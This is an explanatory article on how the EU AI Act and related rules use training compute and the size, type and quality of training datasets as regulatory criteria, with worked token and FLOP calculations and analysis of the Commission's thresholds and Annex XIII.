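# Dataset size, data type and data quality as criteria in AI regulation

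## How training data enters the law

Training data is the material from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns, such as text, images, sound recordings and DNA sequences. Under some AI laws, a developer's obligations depend on how much data it used, what kind of data it was, or how good it was. The developer may have to report to a government, publish a description of the data or meet a quality standard. The main examples come from the European Union, the United States and China.

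The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, began as a law about the uses of AI, such as hiring. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes how ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still working on the bill, and they added a parallel set of rules for large models with many uses. Those rules depend largely on how much computation was used to train a model, which is determined by the model's size and the amount of training data.

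### Tokens, parameters and epochs

Before a language model can learn from a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are often fragments of words. One tokeniser might cut "unlearnable" into three tokens, "un", "learn" and "able", while another that cuts at every letter would produce eleven. In other kinds of data, a token can be a small patch of an image or a single amino acid in a protein. At one token per amino acid, human insulin comes to 51 tokens.

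Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) collected 20.3 million web documents containing 16.2 billion words for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their tokeniser turned these into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. A different tokeniser would have produced a different total from the same documents.

Training changes a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The equation of a straight line, y = ax + b, has two parameters, and fitting a line to points on a graph means finding good values for a and b. Training a language model is a similar process on a far larger scale. The model predicts the next token in a text, and the training program measures the prediction's error, called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Kaplan and colleagues experimented with models that had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters.

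Developers often train a model on the same data more than once, and each full pass is called an epoch. Three epochs on a dataset of 1 billion unique tokens amount to 3 billion training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe an unnamed language model whose developer ran through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for about 10 trillion training tokens. Whether that dataset is small or huge under a rule depends on whether the rule counts unique tokens or training tokens. Repeated tokens still add something, but less with each pass. A formula in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) assumes that their value decays exponentially.

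### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operations. People easily confuse this total with FLOP per second, which measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, an AI training chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running one for a week comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

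A developer can also estimate the figure without looking at any chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, repeats included. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, following the count by Kaplan and colleagues. The forward pass, which makes a prediction, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to six.

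Take a model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

That much computation would take about 3,200 A100 chips running at full speed for a week, or twice as many at the 50 per cent utilisation that the European Commission assumes in its examples. It is six times the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as part of its test for a "general-purpose AI model", the Act's term for a model of significant generality that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

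The formula is an approximation for dense transformers. A transformer is the usual design for a language model, and a dense one uses every parameter to process every token. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so multiplying by all of them gives too high a figure.

The formula also leaves out the cost of relating each token to the others in the context, the stretch of text that the model handles at once. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this cost because their models' width was well above one twelfth of the context length. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The European Commission repeats this condition in a footnote but, apparently by mistake, replaces the width with the number of parameters. Almost any model meets that version, since models have billions of parameters but widths only in the thousands.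 For example, a model of width 4,096 trained throughout on contexts of 100,000 tokens would easily meet it. Yet by Kaplan and colleagues' method of counting, the model's true compute would be about three times what the formula gives, far outside the 30 per cent margin of error that the guidelines allow. The formula is accurate enough for shorter contexts.

Because P and D are multiplied, different amounts of data can give the same result. A model with 100 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens also comes to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission regards this as an advantage, since a single threshold can replace separate ones for model size and data size. Developers may also calculate the figure from the number of chips, the hours they run, their speed and their utilisation, without using the size of the dataset.

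Heim and Koessler argue that compute still serves as an indirect measure of the amount of data, provided that developers choose the most efficient ratio of parameters to tokens. Otherwise, models trained with similar compute can have very different token counts. Two of the Commission's examples used nearly the same compute, but their token counts differ by a factor of more than three. One has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The other, the model with 164 epochs, has 2.6 billion parameters and about 10 trillion training tokens, at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

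### Size, type and quality

Size is the easiest property of a dataset to put in a rule, because someone can count it, in tokens or in bytes. It matters because models tend to get better with more data, in a fairly regular way. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a widely used formula for this in 2022, which *Fast and Simplex* (2025), a paper on model design, restates. With P for parameters, it reads:

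L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the part of it that no model can remove, because language is never fully predictable. The next term is the error from having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the error from having limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. More data shrinks the last term but does not change the other two. In a related formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for models limited only by data, doubling the dataset lowers the loss by only about 6 per cent.

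Type is what the data records, such as English prose, computer code, photographs or DNA sequences. It is a category with no magnitude, so it can't be inferred from a token count or a compute figure. A model trained on novels and one trained on virus genomes can have the same P, D and C, but a government worried about biological weapons would care a great deal which was which. Lawmakers have therefore singled out biological sequence data, meaning strings that record the order of units in DNA, RNA or proteins. Type is easy to establish when a dataset is all of one kind, but harder when it is mixed, because somebody has to decide how much of one kind is enough.

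Data quality is how well the data serves a stated purpose. Its components include accuracy, completeness, representativeness and lack of duplication, and a dataset can have some of these without the others. The records of a single hospital may be accurate and complete but represent the country's patients badly, though they might be ideal for a study of that hospital. Heim and Koessler conclude that there is no objective or standardised way to measure data quality. It has no unit comparable to the token, which is used to measure dataset size.

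Developers instead use rough signs of quality. Kaplan and colleagues built their dataset from web pages linked on the forum Reddit, keeping only those whose link had earned at least 3 "karma", Reddit's points for popularity. They describe this as a heuristic for whether people found the page interesting or useful. The filter may well have removed a lot of junk, but it doesn't test whether a page is accurate.

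Filtering a dataset for quality also makes it smaller. Heim and Koessler note that good data can make up for a smaller amount of it, while more data does not guarantee a better model if the data is poor. *Fast and Simplex* treats the supply of sufficiently high-quality tokens as an emerging bottleneck, which suggests that a raw token count will become less informative as developers select their data more carefully. Heim and Koessler's ranking of possible regulatory measures lists "amount and quality of training data" as a single item and grades its ease of measurement as medium. That grade combines size, which anyone with the files can count, and quality, which has no agreed measure.

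### Why a regulator looks at inputs

Regulators would ideally test a model to find out what it can do, but they cannot test it until training is under way, and even a finished model may have unexpected capabilities. *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble on the European Commission's AI Act site, states that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after it is on the market. Until then, a model's inputs are what regulators can know about it, so the recital treats training compute as one of several relevant approximations for capability.

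A large training run can tie up tens of thousands of chips, so companies work out beforehand how big the model will be and how much data it will need. Recital 112 of the EU AI Act relies on this planning. A developer must notify the authorities within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which can happen before training ends. Above this threshold, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model is a "model with systemic risk" and applies stricter duties.

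All this makes the input a proxy, a measurable quantity that regulators use in place of what they care about. According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk and defend it only as an initial filter, an easy way to decide which models deserve closer study. CERRE is more doubtful, questioning whether compute is a sufficient or even a necessary criterion for risk. The filter argument answers part of this objection, since closer study can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but dangerous models below the threshold never get that study.

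The best reason to consider data separately from compute is that a compute figure would miss cases such as a small model trained on unusual data. Compute gives some indication of a dataset's size, but none of its type or quality.

### Four legal uses

A law can make data part of a threshold that decides who is covered. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a lower compute threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A threshold lets developers know in advance whether they are covered, but it requires a number or a clear yes-or-no test. It can therefore use dataset size or data type, but not data quality, which has no unit of measurement.

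An authority can instead weigh data as one factor among several. The European Commission may designate a particular model below 10^25 FLOP as a model with systemic risk, and *Article 51*, on the European Commission's site, refers it to seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. One is "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens". A factor can be as vague as quality because no one has to set a threshold for it, but developers cannot tell beforehand how heavily it will count.

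Some rules require only disclosure. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training, whatever the quality of the data. Other rules set a standard that the data itself must meet. Article 10 of the same Act does this for high-risk systems, which are AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring or in the safety components of regulated products.

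In a threshold or a list of factors, data usually stands in for capability, so the rule works only as well as the data predicts capability. Disclosure rules and quality standards can address concerns about the data itself. The European Commission connects the public summary of training data with the fact that the data may include copyrighted work. A rights holder's complaint does not depend on how capable the resulting model is, and neither does the complaint of a job applicant rejected by a hiring system that learned from skewed records.

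## The EU definition of a general-purpose model

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. Open-source releases are partly exempt. A developer whose model falls outside the definition has none of these duties, whatever data the model was trained on. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

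### What the Act says about data

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model mainly by what it can do. The model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and be suitable for building into a variety of other products. The definition mentions data only in a clause about models trained on "a large amount of data" through "self-supervision at scale". That clause begins with "including", so it gives an example and not a condition. A large dataset is neither necessary for a sufficiently general model to qualify nor enough to qualify a model that can do only one thing.

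Data has a larger role in recital 98, which says that a model should be considered to have significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. This test uses a model's inputs as a proxy for its abilities, but sets a numerical threshold only for parameters. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which opened in April 2025, acknowledged that the recital does not specify what counts as "a large amount of data".

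In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself. In supervised learning, people label the examples, for instance by marking which photographs show a cat. In self-supervised learning, the training program hides part of the data and the model predicts it. Next-token prediction works this way because the text contains the token that followed. Since no one has to label the data, a model can be trained to predict nearly every token in a collection of trillions. The method also has some connection with generality, since predicting the next word of recipes, court judgments and computer code takes many different skills. Self-supervision is not essential, however, and Recital 97 also mentions unsupervised and reinforcement learning as typical methods.

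### From a large amount of data to 10^23 FLOP

The AI Office proposed a compute threshold rather than specifying a number of tokens alongside the billion parameters in recital 98. It argued that a full list of the tasks a general-purpose model must perform was impossible, and that benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, were too immature to classify models reliably. Many developers would have to classify their own models, so they needed a criterion that was easy to check. Compute also reflects both model size and the number of training examples, so one threshold could replace two.

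The European Commission gives the same reasoning in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable approach at present. A model meets the Commission's "indicative criterion" if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (speech or text, including computer code), images from text or video from text.

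The second half of the criterion concerns a model's outputs and does not directly test its training data. The European Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it holds that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. This matters for biological models, many of which produce sequences rather than language. The type of training data can still serve as supporting evidence. In the Commission's example of a covered model, trained with 10^24 FLOP, the broad range of text in the training data is a further sign of generality.

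Rearranging the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D gives the amount of data that the threshold implies for a model of any size:

D ≈ 10^23 / (6 × P)

| Parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 28 trillion |
| 1 billion | 17 trillion |
| 3.8 billion | 4.4 trillion |
| 10 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| 100 billion | 170 billion |

"A large amount of data" therefore no longer has a fixed size. A model with a billion parameters, the minimum in recital 98, needs about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the Commission's compute threshold, some 730 times the size of the dataset that Kaplan and colleagues built in 2020. A model with 100 billion parameters needs only a hundredth as many. Repeated tokens count towards the total, and one of the Commission's examples passes the threshold with only 61 billion unique tokens.

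### Why the threshold rose tenfold

The AI Office first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the final text, also notes that the final text dropped a legal presumption. Under the draft, the AI Office would have presumed that a model above the threshold was general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The lower figure came from four unnamed models with roughly one to a few billion parameters. Their compute ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a factor of 40. The final guidelines omit two of them, one with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^22 FLOP) and one with 1 billion parameters and the lowest compute of the four. The European Commission explains in a footnote that it removed these models because non-commercial groups had trained them only for research, which made them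 unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. It added six others, all above 10^23 FLOP.

This explanation concerns who trained the models and why, which has no bearing on whether they could perform a wide range of tasks, the test in Article 3(63). The annex that justifies the threshold lists parameters, tokens and chip hours but no test results, so it shows how much compute developers typically use to train small models, but not at what point a model becomes general. The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model of about a billion parameters trained on large amounts of data "as of the time of writing". If developers keep training small models on more data, the typical figure will rise, but a model that was general in 2025 will still be general.

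Many university groups could have afforded a training run at the draft threshold, which was a practical argument for the change. Heim and Koessler put the cost of chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, assuming what they call an optimistic rental price. Cost rises in proportion to compute, so the chips would cost about $70,000 for 10^23 FLOP and about $7,000 for 10^22 FLOP.

### Two models on either side of the line

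Two of the Commission's unnamed examples, both language models, show how the criterion treats data. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Model C has 0.6 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens:

6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Model C is less than a sixth of the size of model A, but it is above the threshold and model A is below it, because model C was trained on more tokens. If model C had been trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, as model A was, it would have needed only 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

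Recital 98 suggests the opposite classification. Model C has fewer than a billion parameters, but nothing in the recital prevents a smaller model from qualifying, so including it is defensible. Unless 3.3 trillion tokens does not count as a large amount of data, which most people would say it does, excluding model A is harder to reconcile with the recital, because model A also has well over a billion parameters.

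It is also doubtful that model C is the more capable of the two. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, their formula for the loss becomes:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/P^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

This gives about 2.04 for model A and 2.18 for model C. Lower loss is better, so by this formula model A, which the criterion leaves out, is the better model. The comparison is rough, because the two developers may have used very different data and 36 trillion tokens lies far outside the experiments behind the constants. Loss is also not the same as generality. Still, each extra token lowers the loss in this formula by less than the one before, while adding the same amount to the model's compute. A developer can therefore push a very small model over the compute threshold with data that improves it only slightly.

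For a model near the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, classification also depends on how compute is measured. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the reported figure, so the true compute of a model reported at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP could be as low as 9.1 × 10^22. The Commission's example of an image generator, model B, is even closer to the threshold. The developer reported 200,000 hours on A100 chips, and the Commission assumed 50 per cent utilisation, which gives just under 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft used 56 per cent for a model with the same specifications, which gave 1.2 × 10^23. At 45 per cent, model B would fall below the threshold.

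### Compute compared with other measures

Heim and Koessler compared compute with ten other measures that a regulator might use. They call the ranking a first pass and judge each measure as if all the others stayed fixed. Five of the eleven rows bear most directly on the Commission's choice:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Externally verifiable |
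|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | High |
| Amount and quality of training data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Compute and data get the same grade for their correlation with risk, so the case for using compute is practical. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. A developer who wants to stay below a compute threshold generally has to accept a weaker model. Parameter counts are easier to manipulate, since a developer can prune a finished model, removing some of its parameters, without necessarily making it less capable. Capability evaluations correlate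 better with risk, but developers can game them, and they can't be run until there is a model to test.

The weak point of the compute threshold is that it does not account for data quality. If the developer of model C had kept only the best third of its tokens, training on those 12 trillion tokens would have taken 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the threshold, and the model might have been about as good.

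Synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, widens this gap. For the 10^23 criterion, the European Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. At about two operations per parameter for each token, generating a trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the threshold. None of this compute counts towards the classification of a small model trained on those tokens. For the 10^25 presumption of systemic risk, however, developers must include the compute spent on generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible.

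Heim and Koessler's argument also supports a different use of compute, which is to identify the general-purpose models that might cause large-scale harm. They argue that risks to copyright and privacy arise regardless of training compute, and that regulators should address them through duties on all general-purpose models. Their example is the duties in Article 53 of the Act, such as the copyright policy and the training summary. Under the Commission's criterion, whether those duties apply now depends largely on compute. The 3.3 trillion tokens used to train model A could easily include thousands of copyrighted books, but rights holders would normally get no summary of the training data.

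The Commission would presumably answer that the Act limits these duties to models of significant generality, and that somebody has to set a threshold that small developers can identify. That is a fair defence of having a simple test, but a weaker one of this particular figure, which the Commission derived from developers' usual practice.

### Exceptions in both directions

The criterion does not settle every case. Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model that meets it is still not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it lacks significant generality or cannot perform a wide range of tasks competently. A model that fails the criterion is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it has both qualities. (The European Commission worded this awkwardly, so that a "general-purpose AI model" in the first half of a sentence turns out not to be one in the second.)

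Most of the worked examples concern models that are too narrow. A system trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech produces text and has ten times the necessary compute, but it falls outside the definition if transcription is all it does well. The same applies to models that only read text aloud or compose songs. Without these exceptions, the criterion would count some narrow models as general-purpose because of the large amount of compute used to train them. A chess or weather model trained with as much compute does not meet the criterion, because it generates none of the listed outputs.

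The final guidelines contain no example of the other exception. The AI Office's draft described a model trained only on speech, which the presumption for text and images did not cover but which performed about as wide a range of tasks as text models. The final criterion includes speech, and the example has been removed. Developers of compact language models like model A have little guidance on whether theirs is an exceptional case. Such cases may become more common. Heim and Koessler expect better training methods to keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability, so more models with broad abilities should end up below a fixed threshold.

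Developers can dispute the criterion, because the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. It has promised to review them as technology and the market change, and may use benchmarks to classify models in future. In May 2026, the Commission's page for the guidelines still offered only the text of 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake for 2025. The EU amended the Act itself in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but none of the amendments that Mondaq lists concerns the definition of a general-purpose model.

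## The EU criterion of dataset quality or size measured in tokens

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach many users or because they could do widespread harm, for instance to public health or fundamental rights. Models normally get this status because of their training compute, but the European Commission can also designate a model based on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the quality or size of its dataset.

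### Presumption and designation

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. The amount of data matters here only because it increases training compute. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, a dense model passes 10^25 FLOP at about 46 billion parameters if it is trained on 36 trillion tokens, and at about 500 billion if it is trained on 3.3 trillion.

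A developer has to estimate the compute before the main training run begins, so the two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission can start before training does. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to monitor the compute throughout the model's development and use. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for the compute to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and for a description of the method used to estimate it. It does not ask for a description of the dataset at this point, although a developer who calculates compute from parameters and tokens will presumably have to give the token count.

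Under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4), the Commission can also designate a model if it finds, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who support enforcement. The panel has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

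Under Article 90(1)(a), the panel can issue an alert that may lead to designation only if it suspects a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An unusually large dataset would hardly support that suspicion by itself. When the Commission acts on its own initiative, it only needs to find equivalent capabilities or impact.

| | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Designation under Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|
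| Who acts first | The developer, by notifying | The Commission, alone or after an alert |
| Role of data | Adds to compute; can help rebut the presumption | One of seven criteria |
| When the duties begin | When the model meets the condition | When the Commission informs the developer |
| How to contest the status | Arguments submitted with the notification | Request for reassessment after six months |

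If a developer passes 10^25 FLOP without notifying the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model based on compute alone, without applying the criteria in Annex XIII. The duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can also fine the developer.

However a model acquires the status, its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. An open-source developer also loses the exemption from the Act's documentation duties.

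After the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the developer must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and the request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. A finished model's training data rarely changes, so it will seldom provide a new reason. But the most advanced models keep improving, so the Commission does not regard high-impact capabilities as a fixed level, and a dataset that was exceptional at the time of designation may be ordinary two years later.

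### The seven criteria

Annex XIII requires the Commission to take into account:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens"
- (c) training compute, or indications of it such as the estimated cost, duration and energy consumption of training
- (d) the model's types of input and output, including specific ones such as biological sequences
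- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use
- (f) its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model
- (g) the number of registered end users

The list binds the Commission and creates no duties for developers, so point (b) does not require them to count tokens. Recital 111 calls for "an overall assessment" of the criteria, so dataset size alone neither guarantees nor rules out designation. If the Commission ignored the dataset altogether, the developer could presumably challenge the decision in the EU courts, because the Act requires the Commission to consider it.

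The Commission also has to find out what a model below 10^25 FLOP was trained on. The AI Office can ask most developers of general-purpose models for their technical documentation. Exempt open-source developers must still publish the summary of training content, but they do not have to draw up that documentation. The Commission may therefore have little evidence on point (b) for their models at first.

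### The wording of point (b)

Copies of the annex differ by one word. The official text has "quality or size", as does the copy in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, and recital 111 also uses "or". INNOQ's *Annex XIII*, part of an online browser for the Act, has "quality and size". The official wording lets the Commission rely on size alone, attach importance to a small dataset because it is very good, or consider both properties. "And" would require it to examine both every time.

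Point (b) also sets no numerical threshold, unlike the presumption of 10^25 FLOP or the 10,000 business users in point (f). A developer with 20 trillion tokens can't tell from the annex whether that is a lot. Since designation depends on equivalence with the most advanced models, the natural comparison is with the datasets used to train those models, but developers often keep the size of these datasets secret.

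Tokens are only an example of a unit, so the Commission could instead count images, hours of audio or bytes, which would avoid the discrepancies between tokenisers. A token count contains no information about quality, although "measured through tokens" could be read literally as applying to quality as well as size. A dataset of duplicated advertisements can have the same token count as one of carefully edited reference works.

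The annex also does not specify whether to count unique tokens or training tokens. The phrase "size of the data set" favours unique tokens, because going through a dataset again does not make it larger. Unique tokens would also be more informative. Anyone who knows the parameters and compute of a dense model can work out its training tokens, so a count of training tokens would add almost nothing to points (a) and (c). In the Commission's example with 164 epochs, the developer had only 61 billion unique tokens, which could not be worked out from the parameters and compute.

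The quality of a dataset depends on its purpose, and point (b) does not specify one. Designation usually depends on whether the model is as capable as the most advanced ones, so "quality" presumably means how much the data contributes to capability. On that reading, a developer who removes errors and duplicates from the data makes designation more likely, whereas Article 10 requires good data for high-risk systems.

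According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The phrase therefore dates from the later negotiations, which led to a political agreement in December 2023. Recital 111 repeats the criterion without explaining why it joins quality and size with "or", or why tokens are the example. The first three points of the annex (parameters, data and compute) are the three quantities that Kaplan and colleagues related to a language model's loss in 2020. This is at most a clue to what the drafters had in mind. In such research, dataset size is a variable in an equation, and researchers usually try to hold quality constant.

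### Applying the criterion to a model

Model C, the Commission's example with 0.6 billion parameters, shows how dataset size can mislead. It was trained on 36 trillion tokens, a very large number for any model. But its training took only 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about one seventy-seventh of the threshold for the presumption, and a model that small is very unlikely to match the most advanced ones. A hypothetical model with 40 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens would have the same dataset size under point (b) but about 67 times the compute. In an overall assessment, the Commission would presumably give little weight to model C's data because its parameter count and compute are so low.

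There is a better case for including data quality in the annex than dataset size. The hypothetical model with 40 billion parameters takes 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is 14 per cent below the threshold. If the developer trained it on only half of the tokens, the compute would fall to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With data of equal quality, the loss would rise only from about 1.86 to 1.87, according to the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which is a rough guide at this scale. If the developer kept the better half of the data, the model could easily be more capable than one trained on all of it.

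Neither the compute nor the token count would show this improvement. The Commission could consider it under the word "quality" in point (b) or through the evaluations in point (e). Evaluations are more direct evidence, so data quality would be most useful before there is a model to test, or later to explain an unexpectedly good result.

The Commission's public explanations suggest that it has criteria other than data in mind. In a set of questions and answers, it lists evaluations of capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples of the criteria, but not data. Its AI Act Service Desk adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for designation. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) studied reach for the Commission's Joint Research Centre in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. Recital 111, however, lists the dataset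 first among its examples.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) raise a more basic objection to the comparison with the most advanced models. They argue that the compute threshold may miss small systems embedded in critical infrastructure while catching large models that few people depend on. They acknowledge that Annex XIII is broader, but argue that it still relies on an idea of systemic risk limited to the most advanced models. They see no clear reason why large-scale discrimination or hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) should count as systemic only when such a model causes them.

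This is a serious problem for point (b), because skewed or inaccurate data can contribute to both harms. If quality matters only as a sign of capability, bad data makes a designation less likely, even where it makes the model more harmful. Hacker and colleagues also describe how institutions that use models trained on similar datasets may all make the same mistake at once. The Commission could not detect that risk by measuring one model's dataset, because it comes from the overlap between the datasets of several models.

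The Commission might be able to designate a model with very many users even if it is not among the most capable, because Article 51(1)(b) refers to "capabilities or an impact". But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so it is unclear how far the Commission could go in designating a widely used but mediocre model.

### Data as evidence against the presumption

When the developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP notifies the Commission, it may cite the model's training data to argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk because it lacks high-impact capabilities. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, along with benchmark results and anything else that affects capability. The developer cannot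 rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model still poses systemic risks even when its developer is taking steps to reduce them.

Under paragraph 35 of the guidelines, developers should send as evidence the information they have about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark scores. The European Commission also strongly advises them to include other relevant details, such as the architecture, the number of parameters, the number of training examples, and the techniques used to curate and process the data.

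Suppose that a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 200 billion unique tokens for 100 epochs. This amounts to 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The presumption applies, but the model is probably weaker than one trained on 20 trillion different tokens, since repeated data adds less with each pass. The developer could use the number of unique tokens to support its case. The "number of training examples" that the Commission asks for might not help, because elsewhere in the guidelines the Commission multiplies this number by the number of parameters to approximate compute. For a language model, it therefore means training tokens, including repeats. The developer should give both the number of unique tokens and the total number of training tokens.

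Narrow or poorly filtered data may explain why a model is less capable than its compute suggests, but evidence of careful data selection weakens that argument. Because the Commission only advises developers to include details about curation, a developer might be tempted to leave out the unfavourable ones. This would be risky, because the Commission can reverse a decision to accept the developer's arguments if it later learns that it relied on substantially incomplete or misleading information. The developer must also notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, as they could after further training on much better data.

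The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer, but it may still designate the model later under Annex XIII. The Commission could therefore examine the same dataset twice, first as part of the developer's defence and later as a possible ground for designation.

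### The position in late 2026

The Commission can change both the threshold and the annex through delegated acts, legal measures that it adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Under Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance after algorithms improve. The Commission's questions and answers also mention the possibility of additional thresholds.

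Article 52(4) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) allows the Commission to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission could use this power to define dataset size as the number of unique tokens, or to set a figure for it. Under Article 97(2), these powers initially last until 1 August 2029 and renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

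In February 2026 the Commission appeared to favour work on the compute threshold over work on the criteria for systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and the criteria among the "de-prioritised" items. It was unclear whether the Commission would still adopt the de-prioritised items in 2026.

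A review may leave the threshold unchanged. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold dated from 2023, and he reported that tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months. If so, the presumption will cover many models that are well behind the most advanced ones, and more developers will have reason to contest it with evidence about their data.

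Raising the threshold would reduce that problem but make designation more important. At 10^26 FLOP, for example, a dense model trained on 36 trillion tokens could have up to about 460 billion parameters without falling under the presumption. The Commission would probably have to rely on Annex XIII to designate an unusually capable model below the new threshold. It would then need a clear account of how it weighs the criteria, work that the February note postponed.

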